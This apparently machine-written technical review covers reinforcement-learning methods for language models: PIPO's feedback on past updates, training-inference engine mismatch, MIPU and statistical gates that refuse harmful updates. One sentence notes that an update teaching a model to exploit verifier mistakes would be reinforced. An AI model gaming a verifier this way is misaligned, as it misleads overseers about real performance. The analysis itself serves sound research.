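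The size of the gain is less certain. Scores on the AIME 2025 competition change in steps of 3.7 percentage points, or about one question, and each AMC 2023 question is worth 2.5 points. For the 8-billion-parameter model with GSPO, one extra AIME question and two extra AMC questions account for 1.7 of the 2.8 points gained. The gains on MATH-500 were 1.0 to 2.2 points, too small to detect reliably in a single comparison on a benchmark of that size.

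Even the baseline score is uncertain. An earlier version of the paper reports two averages for plain GRPO with the 4-billion-parameter model, 43.9% in the main comparison and 45.0% in a test of PIPO's settings. PIPO's average also differs, at 46.1% and 47.9%. PIPO scores higher than GRPO in both, by 2.2 and 2.9 points, but the unexplained differences between the two sets of results, 1.1 points for GRPO and 1.8 for PIPO, are large compared with those gains.

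Wang and colleagues also trained the 4-billion-parameter model on programming problems and on tool use, which requires calling external functions correctly, and report gains there too. In a separate study of science questions with Qwen3-8B, adding PIPO to SDPO raised the average from 69.9% to 73.8%, a larger gain than any in the mathematics table. This may be because SDPO's own loss doesn't use the reward, so PIPO adds that information.

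The worst result comes from the same study, where PIPO lowered GRPO's chemistry score from 72.9% to 60.5%. PIPO doesn't always lower chemistry scores, since in an earlier experiment with the 4-billion-parameter model it raised GRPO's from 81.0% to 83.6%. The loss could come from one bad run, but a method for correcting harmful updates should prevent a 12-point drop.

Wang and colleagues repeated training with three random seeds, which gives only a rough idea of how much results vary. The difference between two three-run averages would have a standard error of about 0.8 points if their runs varied as much as Sullivan and Koller's Qwen runs, and about 3.3 points if they varied as much as the Llama runs. A 2-point gain would be fairly convincing in the first case but not in the second. No other team seems to have published a replication.

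PIPO takes little extra compute because the second update reuses responses the model has already generated. Wang and colleagues report on their project page that it adds 12.0% to 19.3% to the time per step, but training still reaches a given accuracy sooner than with GRPO.

### How often does the feedback have the right sign?

Wang and colleagues prove that the second update moves the policy in a direction that increases J, apart from a small error that depends on the step size. If the last update raised J, its direction points at least partly along the gradient, so going further that way should help, as should going back if the update lowered J. The proof assumes that the measured change has the same sign as the true change. An earlier version of the paper justifies a similar assumption by the law of large numbers, since the average is taken over many responses.

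In these experiments, the batch average covers far too few prompts to show whether a typical update helped. Under the earlier assumptions about how much prompts differ, the average has a standard error of about 0.029, while a typical update raises J by only 0.0012.

PIPO compares the new average with the mean of eight earlier ones. That mean has its own error, with one-eighth of the variance of a single batch, so the standard error of the difference is

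0.029 × √(1 + 1/8) ≈ 0.031

Suppose every update raises J by g = 0.0012. The last eight batches came from policies one to eight updates older than the current one, an average of 4.5 updates. The expected difference is therefore 4.5g = 0.0054, or 0.18 standard errors. If the error is normally distributed, the comparison will be positive about 57% of the time.

Suppose instead that the last update lowered J by g = 0.0012, after a series of updates that each raised it by g. Compared with the policy just before the last update, the eight earlier policies were lower by 0, g, 2g and so on up to 7g, or 3.5g on average, while the current policy is lower by g. The expected difference is therefore 3.5g − g = 2.5g = 0.003, so the comparison is still positive about 54% of the time.

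PIPO therefore reinforces a typical bad update more often than it weakens one, because the historical average lags behind a model that is improving. An update has to lower J by more than 3.5g, or 0.42 percentage points, before negative feedback becomes more likely than positive. Larger drops are easier to detect:

| True effect of the last update | Chance of negative feedback |
|---|---|
| +0.12 points | 43% |
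| −0.12 points | 46% |
| −1 point | 57% |
| −3 points | 80% |
| −5 points | 93% |
| −10 points | over 99% |

A shorter history lags less but is noisier. If PIPO compared each batch only with the previous one, its feedback on a typical update would have the right sign just 51% of the time.

Wang and colleagues also argue that PIPO reduces GRPO's distorted weighting of very hard and very easy prompts. Their proof uses the exact change in success rate on one prompt, which shrinks as that rate approaches 0 or 1 and so offsets the distortion. The practical method uses a single noisy number for all the prompts in a batch, so the number doesn't shrink for the hard ones.

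Rescaling the advantages makes the weighting more uneven because it gives every mixed group the same total push, including those with only one success. With groups of eight, the average GRPO update gives a prompt with a 1% success rate about 1.4 times as much weight, relative to its true gradient, as one with a 50% success rate. In PIPO's second update, the ratio is about 2.0.

### What else could explain the gains?

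PIPO reduces negative feedback to a tenth of its size but leaves positive feedback unchanged, so noise alone produces a positive multiplier on average. If J never changed, the multiplier would average about +0.43.

With the same standard error and steady gains as before, it averages +0.55 after a typical good update and +0.49 after an equally bad one. These figures assume normally distributed batch averages and allow for the error in estimating σ_past from only eight batches. If both updates use the same learning rate, PIPO adds roughly half an ordinary step or more on each batch, almost regardless of whether the last update helped. The extra training per batch could raise scores on its own, especially in runs of only about 176 updates, where plain GRPO may not have finished learning.

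The tests of PIPO's settings mostly fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues varied λ, the factor that multiplies negative feedback, using GRPO and the 4-billion-parameter model:

| λ | Average score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 45.0% |
| 0 | 46.8% |
| 0.05 | 47.7% |
| 0.1 | 47.9% |
| 0.2 | 46.6% |
| 0.5 | 46.6% |
| 1 | 46.0% |

At λ = 0, PIPO never weakens an update, but it still gains 1.8 points, compared with 2.9 at the best setting. Most of the gain therefore doesn't depend on weakening harmful updates. In the first version of the method, Wang and colleagues got their best results without negative feedback and found that adding it could make training less stable.

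At λ = 1, positive and negative feedback count equally. The average multiplier after a good update falls to about +0.2, and the score falls too. Wang and colleagues attribute the lower score to over-cautious training, in which a strong penalty undoes useful exploration. This is consistent with the sign calculation, since negative feedback often follows an update that helped. The λ = 0.05 and λ = 0.2 runs differ by 1.1 points, as do the two baseline scores, so the exact position of the peak may be chance.

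PIPO could also help by responding to trends in reward. The comparison covers several updates, so the extra step tends to be larger while reward is rising quickly and smaller once it levels off. This acts like a learning rate that adjusts to recent progress, which could be useful even if PIPO never identified a harmful update, though an ordinary learning-rate schedule might do equally well.

Extra training may not be the whole explanation, because PIPO scored only 43.6%, below plain GRPO, with a history of 32 batches instead of eight. The longer history makes the average 16.5 updates old instead of 4.5 and raises the multiplier to about +0.8 if J increases steadily. The resulting extra training should have kept the gain, unless it was too much. The longer history also delays the first correction until almost a fifth of the run is over, but this alone wouldn't push the score below plain GRPO's.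 Wang and colleagues say that long histories underestimate rapid improvement, but when J rises steadily, an older average is lower, which makes the comparison more favourable. This setting has only one score, so chance is also a reasonable explanation.

Two fairly simple controls, neither of which the paper includes, would help separate these explanations. The first would multiply every batch's advantages by the same constant, equal to PIPO's usual average multiplier. The second would apply the multipliers from a real run in shuffled order, which keeps their size and variation but breaks their link to each update's effect. If either version did as well as the original, the content of the feedback would matter little.

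HA-DW kept more than half of its gain without its reward history in a similar test by Yang and colleagues. PIPO might behave differently, but a method can evidently benefit from reweighting its updates without learning much from past rewards.

*LLM-ALSO* (2026), a method for training several agents together, uses a more direct control. A language model proposes changes to the extra rewards that guide the agents. Starting from the same checkpoint, the method trains one copy with each proposed change and one with no change. It adopts a change only if it beats the unchanged copy without making training unstable. The same design could test PIPO by training one copy with the second update and one without it. PIPO itself compares only against earlier policies, so it can't show what would have happened otherwise.

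### Could weak feedback still add up?

The best defence of PIPO is that its feedback can help over a whole run even if it is unreliable on individual updates. If the multiplier is on average slightly higher after good updates than after bad ones, its effect could add up over many updates, just as the useful part of noisy gradients does.

How much this contributes depends on how widely the updates vary in quality. Suppose a second update on the same batch changes J in proportion to the first. With equal learning rates, the average extra gain per update is then roughly

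average multiplier × average ΔJ + covariance of the multiplier and ΔJ

The first part comes from extra training, and a constant multiplier would produce it too. The second part is the feedback's contribution, because it is positive only if better updates tend to get larger multipliers.

If the average multiplier is 0.55 and the average gain is 0.12 percentage points, the first part is their product, about 0.066 points. If the true effects of updates also have a standard deviation of 0.12 points, the second part is only about 0.003 points, one-twentieth as much. The second part grows with the square of the standard deviation, so the two parts are equal when the standard deviation is about 0.5 points. Changing the learning rate of the second update scales both parts equally. Nobody seems to have measured how much the true effects of updates vary for language models, and the noise that hides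 a single update's effect also makes this variation hard to measure.

Feedback is more useful when a run is unstable, because a few updates do far more harm than usual. PIPO would detect a drop of 5 points more than 90% of the time. This fits Wang and colleagues' example of a GRPO run that PIPO stabilized, although one example isn't enough to tell how reliable the protection is.

However, the multiplier averages about −0.4 after a drop of 10 points, so even if PIPO detects the drop, the correction would undo only part of the damage. The historical average also stays high for a while, because seven of the eight batches in the next comparison come from before the drop. The following update will therefore probably get negative feedback too, unless it recovers nearly 9 points at once. If that update was repairing the policy, PIPO would partly reverse the repair. A lower λ reduces the harm from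 this mistake but also weakens the response to the original drop.

The defence also depends on a reliable verifier. If an update teaches the model to exploit the verifier's mistakes, the next batch scores higher and PIPO strengthens that update.

### Other ways to use the past

Other methods use past rewards only to judge the current batch better. Wang and colleagues cite two examples. Single-stream Policy Optimization (SPO) uses a moving average of past rewards as its baseline, so a response can get a useful advantage without a mixed group to compare it with. On-Policy RL with Optimal Reward Baseline (OPO) uses past statistics to reduce noise. Both use the history as a reference level for rewards, so they don't have to detect the tiny effect of one update.

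*Policy Improvement-Guided Replay for Continual Reinforcement Learning* (2026) estimates improvement over a much longer period. It deals with models that learn a series of tasks and must train again on old prompts to avoid forgetting earlier tasks. It compares the probability of correct responses before and after the model learned each task, and chooses the prompts where that probability rose most.

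The paper justifies this with an idealised update that maximises reward minus a penalty for moving away from the old policy. Such an update changes the probability of a response y according to

π_new(y | q) ∝ π_old(y | q) · exp(A(y)/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. For a given prompt, a correct response with a higher advantage under the old policy therefore gains more probability. Software can calculate both probabilities directly for any given response, so this comparison avoids the noise of a batch average, and a whole task usually changes the policy far more than one update does. Real updates don't follow the formula exactly, though, and a few known correct responses can become more likely while the model's overall success rate falls.

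## Can a model improve in training and not in use?

An update can improve a model in the training engine and make it worse in the inference engine, because the two engines give the same text slightly different probabilities. These differences can also distort the updates themselves until training collapses, which is the better documented danger.

### Why the engines disagree

Computers round numbers after each operation, so the result of a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Score Centering Stabilizes Off-policy Reinforcement Learning* (Marek and Ryabinin, 2026) gives an example in a 4-bit format that has no number between 2 and 3. Adding 0.5 and 0.5 and then 2 gives 3. Adding 0.5 to 2 first gives 2.5, which rounds to 2, and adding the other 0.5 gives 2 again.

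The inference engine generates one token at a time, while the training engine processes a whole response in parallel, so they add numbers in different orders. They also use different kernels, the small programs that do the arithmetic on a graphics chip. *Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) points out that even a single kernel can add numbers in a different order when the batch size changes. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their sub-networks, are especially sensitive because a rounding error can change which sub-networks they use.

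The number format determines how large the rounding errors are. Many developers train in BF16, a 16-bit format in which the next number after 1 is about 1.008. Some also quantize the model for generation, which means storing its weights or intermediate results in 8 or even 4 bits to save memory and time. If the training engine keeps the 16-bit version, the two engines' results differ more.

The two engines assign nearly the same probability to most tokens, but Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found some tokens with a probability of 1 in one engine and 0 in the other.

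### How small differences multiply

For a 7-billion-parameter model in 16-bit format, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Training-Inference Mismatch Can On-Policy Distillation Tolerate?*, measured an average gap of 0.0008 per token. This is the average of

log(probability in the inference engine / probability in the training engine)

over the tokens that the inference engine generated. A response's probability is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithms add up. Over 100 tokens the gap is 0.08, and the inference engine typically gives the response about 8% more probability than the training engine does. Over 4,096 tokens it is about 3.3, and since e^3.3 is about 27, the inference engine typically gives the response roughly 27 times as much probability.

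The model's success rate can still be almost the same in both engines, because many different responses reach the same answer. In *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025) generated responses from a 1.5-billion-parameter model in three number formats. The model solved between 28.4% and 30.9% of the AIME 2024 problems, a difference that could easily be noise.

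Quantization can cause a much larger gap. When Yu, Wang and colleagues stored every layer of their 7-billion-parameter model in 8 bits for generation, its answers were almost never correct. Most of the gap came from the attention data that the engine stores for the first layer. With one 8-bit recipe, keeping only that data in 16 bits cut the gap from 0.52 per token to 0.0037.

### How the mismatch distorts updates

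Marek and Ryabinin explain the damage with a task in which every response earns a reward of 1, so there is nothing to learn. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.50 in the training engine and 0.52 in the inference engine. The token appears slightly more often than its training probability implies, so REINFORCE raises its score on average, in proportion to 0.52 − 0.50 = 0.02. Once the training probability reaches 0.52, the same rounding bias may put the inference probability at 0.54, and the drift continues. GRPO's group advantages weaken this drift but don't remove it, because they average to zero over a group but not at each point within a response.

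To test whether mismatch alone can cause a collapse, the zero-mismatch study built VeXact, an inference engine whose probabilities exactly match the training engine's. With VeXact, a 30-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model trained with REINFORCE reached an average training reward of 0.753. When only the inference engine was changed to a standard one, the reward reached 0.574 by step 280 and then fell to 0.255. In GRPO runs with a 1.7-billion-parameter model, training with VeXact stayed stable for all three random seeds tested.

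The same study checked whether each token's probability rose when its advantage was positive and fell when it was negative. During the first ten updates on school-level word problems, 17.3% of tokens moved the wrong way with the standard engine and none did with VeXact. Many of these movements may have been tiny, so the percentage doesn't show how much reward the model lost.

### Three parts of an improvement

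Liang and colleagues write π for the policy in the training engine and μ for the policy in the inference engine. They split the improvement that users would see into three parts:

J(μ_new) − J(μ_old) = [J(μ_new) − J(π_new)] + [J(π_new) − J(π_old)] + [J(π_old) − J(μ_old)]

The first bracket is the gap between the engines after the update, the second is the gain in the training engine, and the third is the gap before the update. Suppose expected reward rises from 0.50 to 0.52 in the training engine but falls from 0.48 to 0.47 in the inference engine. The brackets are then −0.05, +0.02 and +0.02, which add up to −0.01. The surrogate objective in ordinary training is designed to increase only the second bracket.

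Users lose part of the improvement only if the gap widens. If the inference engine had stayed 0.02 behind, the first and third parts would have cancelled and users would have received the whole gain.

A developer would normally notice such a loss over many updates, because the rewards recorded during training are for responses that the inference engine generated. A developer who serves users with a different engine from the one used in training might not notice it.

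### Reweighting, masking and finer numbers

The textbook correction weights each response by its probability in the training engine divided by its probability in the inference engine. These weights, like those for responses written with help, correct the average update but vary enormously for long responses. If the token differences are independent and normally distributed with the average gap of 0.0008, the average squared weight at 4,096 tokens is about 700. By the same approximation as before, a batch of 1,024 such responses would provide about as much information as one or two unweighted responses.

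Yao and colleagues therefore weight each token separately and cap the weight:

weight = min( π_old(token) / μ_old(token), C )

With a cap C of 2, a token with a probability of 0.50 in the training engine and 0.10 in the inference engine gets a weight of 2 instead of 5. A token with a probability of 0.01 in the training engine and 0.40 in the inference engine gets a weight of 0.025, so it hardly affects the update. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a few tokens of this second kind in a response, or even one, often trigger a collapse.

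The cap brings back some bias. The weights also correct only for the choice of the next token, not for how often the inference engine reaches the text before it.

*When Speed Kills Stability* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) proposes masking, which discards tokens or whole responses whose ratio is too extreme. This removes outliers, but it also biases the update and prevents the model from learning from the discarded text.

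Qi, Liu and colleagues reduce the disagreement itself by running both engines in FP16, another 16-bit format. FP16 distinguishes numbers eight times more finely than BF16 but covers a smaller range, so the software must scale gradients up so that small ones don't round to zero. This made the disagreement over whole responses about 24 times smaller. In their stability test on 1,460 problems, which DPPO later passed, GRPO with BF16 peaked at 73% or 84%, depending on the software, and then collapsed. The best BF16 correction, masking whole responses, reached 95%, and FP16 reached 99%.

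Other comparisons favour different remedies. In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Yu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), three mixture-of-experts models learned from school-level word problems, with three runs per method. Their average scores on five mathematics benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen1.5-MoE | DeepSeek-V2-Lite | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 30.99% | 35.83% | 68.26% |
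| Capped token weights | 31.40% | 36.02% | 69.14% |
| Masked tokens | 34.18% | 36.73% | 68.99% |
| FP16 | 31.02% | 36.07% | 68.53% |
| Cap that depends on the token | 34.78% | 37.16% | 69.88% |

The last row is the researchers' own method. They found that the engines' disagreement, measured in log-odds, is about the same size for likely and unlikely tokens. But the same disagreement changes the probability ratio much more for an unlikely token, so they set the cap at 1 + 2.3(1 − p), where p is the token's probability in the training engine. The cap is about 3.1 when p is 0.1 and 1.23 when p is 0.9. The method did best on all three models, though on the first its lead over masking was about the size of the variation between runs.

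FP16 made little difference in these tests, and it can't remove the error that comes from generating in 8 bits while training in 16. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) instead recommends 8-bit numbers in both engines and reports that this removes the inconsistency quantization causes.

### Slowing down before a collapse

In *Beyond Precision*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue that the mismatch also depends on how training changes the model. When they trained a 4-billion-parameter model, the mismatch surged at about step 300, just as accuracy collapsed. A learning rate ten times lower kept the mismatch small. Capping token weights prevented the collapse, but switching to FP16 and masking did not. By contrast, Qi, Liu and colleagues' runs collapsed with capped token weights and stayed stable with masked responses. Whether either correction works evidently depends on the model and the settings.

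As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues halve the learning rate at regular intervals until it reaches a tenth of its starting value. They base the interval on when response length surges, which they treat as a warning sign. At around step 100, the average response grew from about 1,000 tokens to between 3,000 and 4,000. They prove that the gradient error from mismatch is at most a constant times the square of the response length, so tripling the length raises this limit ninefold.

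The recommended interval is about 1.8 times the step at which the jump occurs. For the 4-billion-parameter model, the jump came near step 110. An interval of 204 steps kept training stable, while one of 250 only delayed the collapse. The factor of 1.8 comes from two models of the same family, so it may not suit others. Smaller steps also slow useful learning, and the method does not check whether an update helped.

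### How MIPU works

Liang and colleagues' method, Monotonic Inference Policy Update (MIPU), adds such a check after a corrected update:

1. MIPU saves the model's parameters and the optimiser's state.
2. The inference engine generates a training batch, and the training engine computes a candidate update with PPO's clipped objective and token weights capped at 2.
3. MIPU copies the candidate to the inference engine, which generates several responses to each prompt in a validation batch.
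4. The verifier scores these responses, and both engines' probabilities for them go into a proxy for the new gap between the engines.
5. If the proxy is too negative, MIPU restores the saved model. Otherwise it keeps the candidate.

The second step targets the last two parts of the decomposition, which together equal J(π_new) − J(μ_old). It applies PPO's clipping only to the change within the training engine. If it instead clipped the ratio between the new training policy and the old inference policy, a token on which the engines already disagreed by 30% would start outside the usual limits of 0.8 and 1.2. When Liang and colleagues tried this version, it clipped far more tokens and produced no sustained improvement.

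The fourth step aims at the remaining part, J(μ_new) − J(π_new). The proxy is

−average(ρ · A)

where A is a response's group advantage and ρ is the typical ratio of its token probabilities, training engine over inference engine. More precisely, ρ is the geometric mean of the ratios.

Suppose the validation batch contains only the divisibility prompt, and two of eight responses are correct. Their advantages are +1.73, and those of the incorrect responses are −0.58. If the engines agree on every response, the advantages cancel and the proxy is zero. If the training engine gives each token of the correct responses 1% more probability than the inference engine does, the proxy is

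−(2 × 1.01 × 1.73 − 6 × 0.58) / 8 ≈ −0.004

without rounding the advantages. The negative value suggests that the training engine favours correct responses more than the inference engine does, so part of the apparent gain may not reach users.

MIPU keeps a candidate if the proxy is at least −c, where c is a tolerance. Over the first 100 steps, c falls from 0.001 to zero for the 4-billion-parameter model and from 0.004 to 0.001 for the 1.7-billion-parameter model. After that, MIPU would reject the candidate in the example under either setting.

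### What the acceptance test leaves out

The proxy compares the new policy across the two engines and leaves out the old policy, so MIPU does not test whether the model has improved. For example, an update that lowers the success rate from 50% to 40% in both engines can pass, and one that raises it from 50% to 55% in the inference engine can fail if the training engine reaches 57%.

Group advantages also discard the model's success rate. If a policy failed on every validation prompt, every advantage would be zero, so the proxy would be zero and MIPU would accept the update. The validation rewards could show this collapse, but MIPU uses them only to compute advantages.

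The proxy is a rough measure even of the gap. It uses the typical ratio for one token instead of the ratio for the whole response, which would be about 21,000 for a 1,000-token response if every token's ratio were 1.01. This keeps the noise low, but a proxy of −0.004 doesn't mean that expected reward differs by 0.004. Liang and colleagues describe the proxy as a risk signal and say that MIPU has no formal guarantee of steady improvement.

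The test has an advantage over comparing average rewards, which a typical update changes far less than sampling noise does. Software can compute both engines' probabilities for a given response directly, and when the engines nearly agree, the proxy stays close to zero whatever the rewards are. With a tolerance of zero, though, the sign of even a tiny proxy determines whether the test accepts the update. If the engines' disagreements were unrelated to which responses were correct, the test would refuse about half of all updates at random.

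### Results with 8-bit generation

Liang and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on mathematics problems, with 8-bit generation to make the mismatch large. The average scores on five benchmarks were:

| Method | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-1.7B |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 64.42% | 50.86% |
| Masking | 63.42% | 51.73% |
| Learning-rate decay | 65.66% | 52.23% |
| Corrected update alone | 65.36% | not tested |
| Acceptance test alone | 62.81% | not tested |
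| MIPU | 66.71% | 53.97% |

MIPU scored 2.29 and 3.11 points higher than GRPO, and 1.05 and 1.74 points higher than learning-rate decay. It also kept its performance until the end of training, while the GRPO, masking and learning-rate runs later collapsed or declined sharply.

The corrected update accounts for 0.94 points of the larger model's gain, and the acceptance test accounts for another 1.35. But 1.08 of those 1.35 points come from AIME 2024 and AMC 2023, which together have only 70 problems. Liang and colleagues report one score per method and don't report how much scores vary between training runs, so a difference of this size could be chance.

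Training with the acceptance test alone prevented a collapse but led to a lower score than GRPO. Nearly all of the difference comes from AMC 2023, so its exact size means little. The paper's explanation is still plausible, since a test can only reject bad updates and can't produce better ones.

To check whether the acceptance test stabilised training only by making the model change less often, the researchers compared the test, without the corrected update, with a control that rolled back updates at random. Training collapsed after a brief peak with the control, which rejected 67.0% of updates, but stayed stable with the test, which rejected 53.5%. The number of rejected updates therefore doesn't explain the stability, and the test was probably selecting updates usefully.

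The control doesn't show which part of the proxy matters. Rejecting updates whenever the engines differed too much, whatever the rewards, might work equally well. The control also doesn't show that the accepted updates raised expected reward. Repeated runs would help, because the timing of a collapse can vary with the random seed.

Liang and colleagues got worse results with a stricter test that required the proxy to be clearly positive. The 4-billion-parameter model got stuck after about 280 steps, as MIPU rolled back one update after another. This is a risk of testing the size of the gap instead of its change, because if the saved policy wouldn't pass the test, most small updates to it will fail too.

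The experiments cover only two fairly small models from one family, on mathematics, with 8-bit generation. With ordinary 16-bit generation the mismatch is usually much smaller, so MIPU may have little to correct. MIPU also has to generate a validation batch after every update, including those it rejects.

Liang and colleagues left out remedies that change the engines, which they consider a separate kind of solution. For developers, though, these remedies are the main alternative. If a model's mismatch comes mostly from one sensitive layer, as in Yu, Wang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model, keeping that layer's data in 16 bits could take less compute than testing every update.

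## Can a harmful update be refused before it is kept?

An update gate keeps the old policy unless a candidate passes a test. It can refuse a badly harmful update with a reasonable amount of evidence. Ruling out small drops in performance takes so much evidence that a strict gate also refuses most good updates.

### A confidence test for each candidate

Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, ask the user for a minimum acceptable performance and an error rate δ, such as 5%. Their algorithm then works as follows:

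1. It puts a fifth of the recorded data in a training set and the rest in a test set.
2. It uses the training set to choose one candidate policy.
3. It uses the test set to calculate a lower confidence bound on the candidate's expected reward.
4. It returns the candidate if the bound reaches the minimum. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays.

The bound exceeds the candidate's true expected reward with probability at most δ. An unacceptable candidate can pass only when that happens, so the algorithm returns one with probability at most δ. The split avoids the selection effect that inflates the best checkpoint's score.

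The recorded data come from earlier policies, so the algorithm has to reweight each outcome. These weights are too noisy for long responses, so a gate for a language model would normally have to generate new responses.

In a simulated task of driving a car out of a valley, the strictest version never changed the policy with 50 recorded attempts but could improve it with 900. Versions with looser statistical assumptions needed less data, and all of them returned unacceptable policies less than 0.6% of the time.

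In these experiments, the minimum stayed at the initial policy's estimated performance, so a later policy could lose all the earlier gains and still pass. Raising the minimum after each success prevents this, but then every candidate has to beat a better policy.

The error rate δ also applies to each test separately, so the chance of at least one error over k tests can be as high as kδ. *Errata for "High Confidence Policy Improvement", ICML 2015* (Thomas, 2017) gives this limit, correcting the original figure of 2δ. At 5% per test, the limit reaches 100% after 20 tests.

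*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead divides a fixed error budget, δ, among the tests. One of its schedules gives test k an error rate of δ/(k(k + 1)). These rates never add up to more than δ, but later candidates face stricter tests. Even an equal split of a 5% budget over 176 updates would roughly triple the already impractical number of prompts needed to detect one update's gain.

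### From 4,229 trials to 117

The type of bound can matter as much as the error rate. Ma and Wu (2026), in *When Validation Stops Learning*, study a gate for a robot policy that learns one task after another. To pass, a candidate policy must raise the success rate on the current task by at least 5 percentage points and lower it by no more than 5 on any earlier task. The gate runs the candidate and a reference policy from the same starting conditions and scores each pair of runs +1 if only the candidate succeeds, −1 if only the reference does, and 0 if both succeed or both fail.

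Suppose the candidate leaves an old skill unchanged, so every pair scores 0. The gate still needs enough pairs to rule out a loss of more than 0.05. The total error budget is 5%, of which the first attempt gets α = 6 × 0.05/π² ≈ 0.0304. There are three comparisons, one for the current task and two for earlier tasks.

A range-based bound uses only the fact that scores lie between −1 and +1. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of n scores misses the true mean by r or more in a given direction with probability at most exp(−nr²/2). Three comparisons with two directions each make six possible errors, so each gets α/6. Setting exp(−nr²/2) equal to α/6 and r to 0.05 gives

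n = 2·ln(6/0.0304) / 0.05² ≈ 4,228.1

or 4,229 pairs after rounding up.

The paired-binomial bound counts wins and losses separately. This makes four possible errors per comparison, or twelve in all, so each gets α/12 ≈ 0.00253. If the candidate really lost at least 5% of pairs, n pairs would contain no loss with probability at most 0.95^n. The gate therefore needs

n = ln(0.00253) / ln(0.95) ≈ 116.6

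or 117 pairs. The range-based bound needs far more because it allows for scores that jump between −1 and +1, even though every observed score was 0. Each pair takes two trials, so the three comparisons cost 25,374 trials with the range-based bound and 702 with the paired one.

Pairing would reduce the required sample size much less for language models, because two independent responses to the same prompt often differ in outcome even if the policy hasn't changed. With an average success rate of 0.5 and the spread between prompts assumed earlier, about 32% of pairs would have different outcomes. Certifying an unchanged policy with the paired bound would then take roughly 1,700 pairs.

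*Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) gives the old and new agents the same random seeds on each task. With a language model, this could keep the two responses identical until the first token where the policies choose differently. Sharing seeds would help most with short responses and very small updates.

### A gate that makes no mistakes and learns less

Ma and Wu tested the gates in a simple simulator in which a policy learns to push objects that slide more or less easily. In each of 32 runs, the policy started with two tasks and then received eight updates, one for each new task. When they ran every gate on the same stream of 256 updates, with 2,000 trials per stage, the paired gate admitted 31.6% and the range-based gate admitted none. With 20,000 trials, the paired gate admitted 89% and the range-based gate admitted none. Neither admitted an update that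 broke the rules.

In a second experiment, each gate's decisions determined which policy the next update started from. With 2,000 trials per stage, the results were:

| Rule | Updates adopted | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Never update | 0% | 31.4% |
| Range-based gate | 0% | 31.4% |
| Paired gate | 37.1% | 59.6% |
| No gate, training on the new task only | 100% | 28.1% |
| No gate, training with replay | 100% | 100% |

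Replay mixes examples from old tasks into each update. None of the replay updates damaged an old skill, so a gate could only have slowed learning. Training on the new task alone did severe damage, and a gate would have been valuable there. The value of a gate therefore depends on how often the ungated updates do harm.

The paired gate's 59.6% also reflects its budget. Each accepted task adds another comparison, which leaves fewer trials for each. After three acceptances, the gate has 166 pairs per comparison but needs at least 185, because its error budget has also shrunk. So it could not accept more than three of the eight updates (37.5%), however good the rest were. It came very close to that limit.

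The sample-size formulas apply to any tests that meet their assumptions, including tests of language models. The experiment proves that a gate can avoid every error and still produce a worse policy. However, its results can't be used to estimate how often updates harm a language model, or how often such a gate would accept them. The simulator always offered an update that left behaviour on old tasks unchanged. But a language model uses the same parameters for different prompts, so almost any update changes its behaviour on many of them.

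### Tolerating some mistakes

Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, relax the error limit. Instead of limiting the chance of even one false acceptance in a run, their gate, TRUST, limits the expected share of false acceptances among the accepted changes. They tested it on agents that revise their own harness, meaning the prompts, memory, tools and workflow around a language model whose weights stay fixed. Averaged over three benchmarks and two models, the results after 30 rounds were:

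| Gate | Gain in test score | Accepted changes that brought no improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Accept any higher validation score | 23.6 points | 45.6% |
| Limit the error in each round | 22.4 points | 1.1% |
| Limit any error in the run (Hoeffding bound) | 2.8 points | 0% |
| Limit any error in the run (Bernstein bound) | 0 points | none accepted |
| TRUST | 24.8 points | 2.8% |

The strictest gates gave almost no benefit. The most permissive gate finished only 1.2 points behind TRUST, even though nearly half of the changes it accepted were no improvement, evidently because the good changes outweighed the bad.

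TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. In the main tests, it counted an acceptance as false only if the change lowered the score by at least 10 points, and it allowed up to 30% of acceptances to be false. A harness change is also much easier to test than a typical weight update, because it can raise a score by several points, while a typical weight update raises it by about a tenth of a point.

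Unlimited data would not completely remove the trade-off. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for programs in general, no automated gate that always reaches a decision can accept every improvement and refuse every other change. The proof uses self-referential programs, though, and sampling noise is the more immediate obstacle for language models.

### Predicting harm instead of measuring it

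Curvature-Aware Policy Optimization (CAPO) needs no test responses because it predicts an update's effect before making it. Melo, Abate and Gal (2025), who introduce it in *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning*, use two formulas for a proposed step Δ:

predicted gain = g·Δ + ½·ΔᵀHΔ

predicted policy change = ½·ΔᵀFΔ

The vector g is the gradient of the expected reward J, and the matrix H describes how that gradient changes with the parameters. If J curves downward along the step, the H term is negative and reduces the predicted gain. The matrix F describes how strongly the parameters affect the token probabilities. The second formula approximates the KL divergence between the old and new policies.

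CAPO calculates both quantities for the step that each token would cause on its own. It keeps the token if the predicted gain lies between a lower and an upper limit and the predicted policy change is below a third limit, δ_F. The tokens it keeps then produce an ordinary update. H and F would be too large to calculate for a whole model, so CAPO calculates them only for the last layer.

Under the theorem's assumptions, the accepted steps together satisfy

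ΔJ ≥ ω − C·√δ_F, with C = 2√2·γ·A_max / (1 − γ)²

where ω is the part of the predicted gain that remains after an allowance for curvature, and A_max is the largest advantage. If ω is at least C·√δ_F, expected reward can't fall.

This guarantee doesn't cover the experiments because it requires the true gain and policy change, which CAPO estimates from one layer and one batch. Like the TRPO paper's bound, it also fails when γ = 1. Even with γ = 0.99 and A_max = 1, C is about 28,000. With rewards between 0 and 1, J can't rise by more than 1, so the policy change would have to stay below about a billionth for the guarantee to apply.

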